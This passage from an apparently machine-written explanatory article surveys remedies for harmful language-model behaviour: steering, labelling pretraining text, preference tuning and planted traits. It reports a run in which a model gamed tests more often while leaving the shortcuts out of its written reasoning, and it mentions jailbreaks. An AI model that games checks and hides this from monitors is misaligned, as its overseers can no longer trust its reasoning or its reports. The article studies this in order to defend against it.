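Li and colleagues went further and argued that a developer who plans to correct a model later may want some toxic text in the corpus. Their reasoning concerns how a model represents concepts. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activations, and a method called activation steering makes output less toxic by pushing the activations away from that direction. But a model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. If $v_t$ is the direction for toxicity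 and $v_o$ the direction for something harmless, both of length 1, then pushing by an amount $s$ along $v_t$ also moves the activations along $v_o$ by

$$s\,(v_t \cdot v_o)$$

With an overlap of 0.8, a push of 10 units against toxicity also moves the harmless concept by 8 units, which may damage the output. The same push moves it by only 4 units if the overlap is 0.4.

In a toy model with only four dimensions, Li and colleagues found that a concept overlapped less with the others as its share of the training data grew. A corpus with very little toxic text might therefore produce a model whose representation of toxicity overlaps with those of other concepts.

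They then trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 and varied the amount of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts, from none to 25%. More 4chan text made the unsteered models more toxic, as expected, but also better at detecting toxicity. With steering, toxicity first fell as the share of 4chan text increased and then rose, so the least toxic steered model had some 4chan text in its training data. Steering also gave a better balance between low toxicity and general ability than fine-tuning or preference tuning.

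The experiment leaves the cause uncertain. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so the models given 4chan text trained on more text in total (up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion) and more informal conversation. A control with the same amount of polite forum text would show whether toxicity itself helped. The "clean" condition wasn't entirely clean, since Mendu and colleagues' audit found some toxic pages in C4. With 4chan text, simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the model's activations only about one percentage point more accurately on average.

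Even if the result holds for larger models, it is useful only to some developers. A company that runs its model on its own computers can steer every response. If it publishes the weights, anyone can turn the steering off, leaving a model more toxic than one trained on C4 alone.

### Labelling bad text instead of deleting it

An older proposal is to keep the bad text but label it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues automatically scored the pretraining text and put a "good" or "bad" marker before each passage. The model learned to predict both kinds, and when someone used it, the prompt began with the "good" marker. In small models, this reduced toxic language, personal information and badly formatted code by up to a factor of ten, with little loss of general ability. The reduction held up against prompts designed to provoke the unwanted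 text, and the method worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by corrective fine-tuning.

Under the mixture argument, the marker is very strong evidence about which kind of writer comes next. Labelling is a form of suppression, because the model learns the bad text thoroughly and the "bad" marker should bring it back. It avoids some of the drawbacks of filtering, since the model still learns to recognise the harm. A label is also less drastic than deletion when the classifier makes a mistake, though a dialect wrongly marked as bad would still disappear from normal output.

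Its protection depends on the marker influencing the output more than the rest of the prompt does. RealToxicityPrompts tested a model called CTRL and found that its marker for Wikipedia style made almost no difference after a toxic opening. Korbak and colleagues' markers described the quality of the text directly, which may be why they worked better.

### What post-training does to an existing habit

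The last premise of the simple rule is that post-training leaves what the model learned from the corpus in place. There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from the standard objective in preference tuning, which rewards good responses and penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. If $p_0$ is the model before this training, $r(x,y)$ the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

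$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Post-training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends on its reward. It can make a response very rare, but it can't reduce a positive probability to zero.

Post-training and filtering can look equally good on neutral prompts but differ greatly on others. Suppose the starting model puts a false countdown on 20% of lamp pages, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the reward for such a page is lower by $5\beta$, training multiplies the odds by $e^{-5}$, about 0.0067, and the rate falls to 0.17%. A sales prompt that multiplies the odds by 100 then raises the rate to 14%. If filtering had first lowered the starting rate to one in a million, the same training and prompt would leave it below one in a million.

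This is the ideal result of one kind of training, and real training only approximates it. Most, but not all, experiments point the same way. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath and return with a little more training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) looked for traces of particular documents in OLMo 2, an open model. It compared two versions, only one of which had trained on the documents, and gave both the same post-training. About nine tenths of the measured difference between the versions remained afterwards. The traces were faint to begin with and concern the memory of documents rather than behaviour, but they suggest that post-training doesn't erase what a model learned earlier.

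The effect of post-training also seems to depend on model size. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) gave models the same tasks many times before and after post-training. In the largest models tested, post-training mostly pushed success rates towards the extremes. The share of tasks solved every time rose from almost zero to 37%, and the share never solved also rose. In the smallest models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, post-training mainly added basic skills that the base models lacked, such as calling tools in the correct format.

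If harms follow the pattern seen in the larger models, a prompt that led the base model to deceive half the time might lead the finished assistant to deceive always or never. An average over many prompts would hide this change. A harm that never appears in the samples might also just be very rare, so sampling alone can't show that it has been removed.

### Harm that post-training adds

Post-training can also create or strengthen bad behavior. Bhalla and colleagues found that preference tuning on Dolci, a widely used open dataset, made a model easier to jailbreak than it had been after supervised fine-tuning. Neither the corpus nor the user's prompt had changed, so the way to fix this harm is to change the preference data.

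To test remedies on a known cause, they planted unwanted traits in Llama 3.1 8B, including overconfidence and the avoidance of conflict. Rewriting 5% of the fine-tuning examples and 5% of the preference pairs to show a trait was enough to teach it. They then repeated the preference tuning with one of four changes:

- **Filtering** removed the parts of the training examples that expressed the trait.
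- **Reward shaping** subtracted points for the trait, so that a response gained nothing by showing it.
- **Activation steering** pushed the model towards the trait during training, so that training had no need to strengthen it further.
- **Inoculation prompting** added an explicit request for the trait to the training prompts. The model could then treat the trait as a response to that request, which was absent when people later used the model.

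All four methods substantially reduced the traits. Filtering was the least reliable for traits that spread over a whole response, because the researchers deleted individual tokens and a tone isn't contained in any particular word. Inoculation prompting works on the same principle as the finding that training on insecure code causes less general misbehaviour when the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code.

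These remedies require the developer to know which trait the training rewards. Bhalla and colleagues look for candidate traits by testing which concepts distinguish the preferred responses in a dataset from the rejected ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a related framework for measuring how much each training pressure in reinforcement learning makes a trait more common.

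### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

A reward can also suppress the signs of a harm and leave the harm itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means gaming the test, for example by making a program pass its checks without doing the job. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

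| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the training was working. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused such talk to disappear.

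A rough calculation suggests that the wording was misleading and that the 61% drop was mostly a drop in how much the model wrote about shortcuts. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as their signs did, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, with unmentioned ones rising from about 11 to 46 and openly discussed ones falling only from about 89 to 80.

A developer could make the same mistake with shop pages. If a reward penalised phrases such as "offer ends soon", the model might drop those phrases but make the "decline" button barely visible instead. A text-based audit would then show an improvement. Whoever checks a remedy should use a measure that the training didn't optimise.

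### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

Who can alter the model often matters more than where a harm came from, so the simple rule gives too much weight to origin. If a company keeps the weights private, it controls all further training, so suppression may be good enough for most harms. If it publishes the weights, anyone can undo suppression, so filtering before pretraining becomes more attractive, particularly for knowledge that few documents contain.

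The severity of the harm matters too. A false countdown that reappears on one page in a thousand is a nuisance, and a shop can catch it with an automatic check. But a developer might accept a substantial loss of useful knowledge to keep instructions for a biological weapon out of a model.

Businesses that use someone else's model can usually change only the prompt. When a sales target in the prompt causes harm, deleting it is easy and addresses the harm directly. Adding a rule against the harm is less dependable. Rules based on human values produced only a modest and statistically uncertain drop in deceptive shop components, and a ban on toxic language had almost no effect on models fine-tuned for reasoning.

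| Diagnosis | Remedy | Who can apply it | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific dangerous knowledge from a small part of the corpus | Filter before pretraining | Developer | Small for a new model, a full pretraining run for an existing one; some useful knowledge | The prompt or a web search supplies the facts |
| A widespread habit in an existing model, such as false countdowns | Fine-tuning on good examples, or preference tuning | Developer, or anyone if the weights are public | Far less than pretraining | The habit returns after more fine-tuning or in an unfamiliar context |
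| The same habit, when a new model is due | Filter or label the corpus, then post-train | Developer | Scoring the whole corpus; errors fall unevenly on dialects | The model works out the harm from harmless text, or a prompt overrides the label |
| Harm that appears only after post-training | Correct the reward or the preference data | Developer | Repeating part of post-training | The harm moves to a form that the reward doesn't measure |
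| A goal or persona in the system prompt | Delete or reword it, and add explicit rules | Whoever wrote the system prompt | Minutes of work, perhaps some sales | Other prompts have the same effect, or a model update weakens the rules |
| A goal that causes harm only because of what the model has learned | The cheapest of the remedies above, tested with the goal in place | Business for the prompt, developer for the training | Depends on the remedy | Tests with a neutral prompt miss the harm |
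| An open request from a user | Training to refuse, and checks on the output | Developer or business | Some legitimate requests refused | Jailbreaks |
| Harmful text from a web search or another tool | Filter the results or restrict the tool | Developer or business | A less useful tool | The filter misses some of the text |
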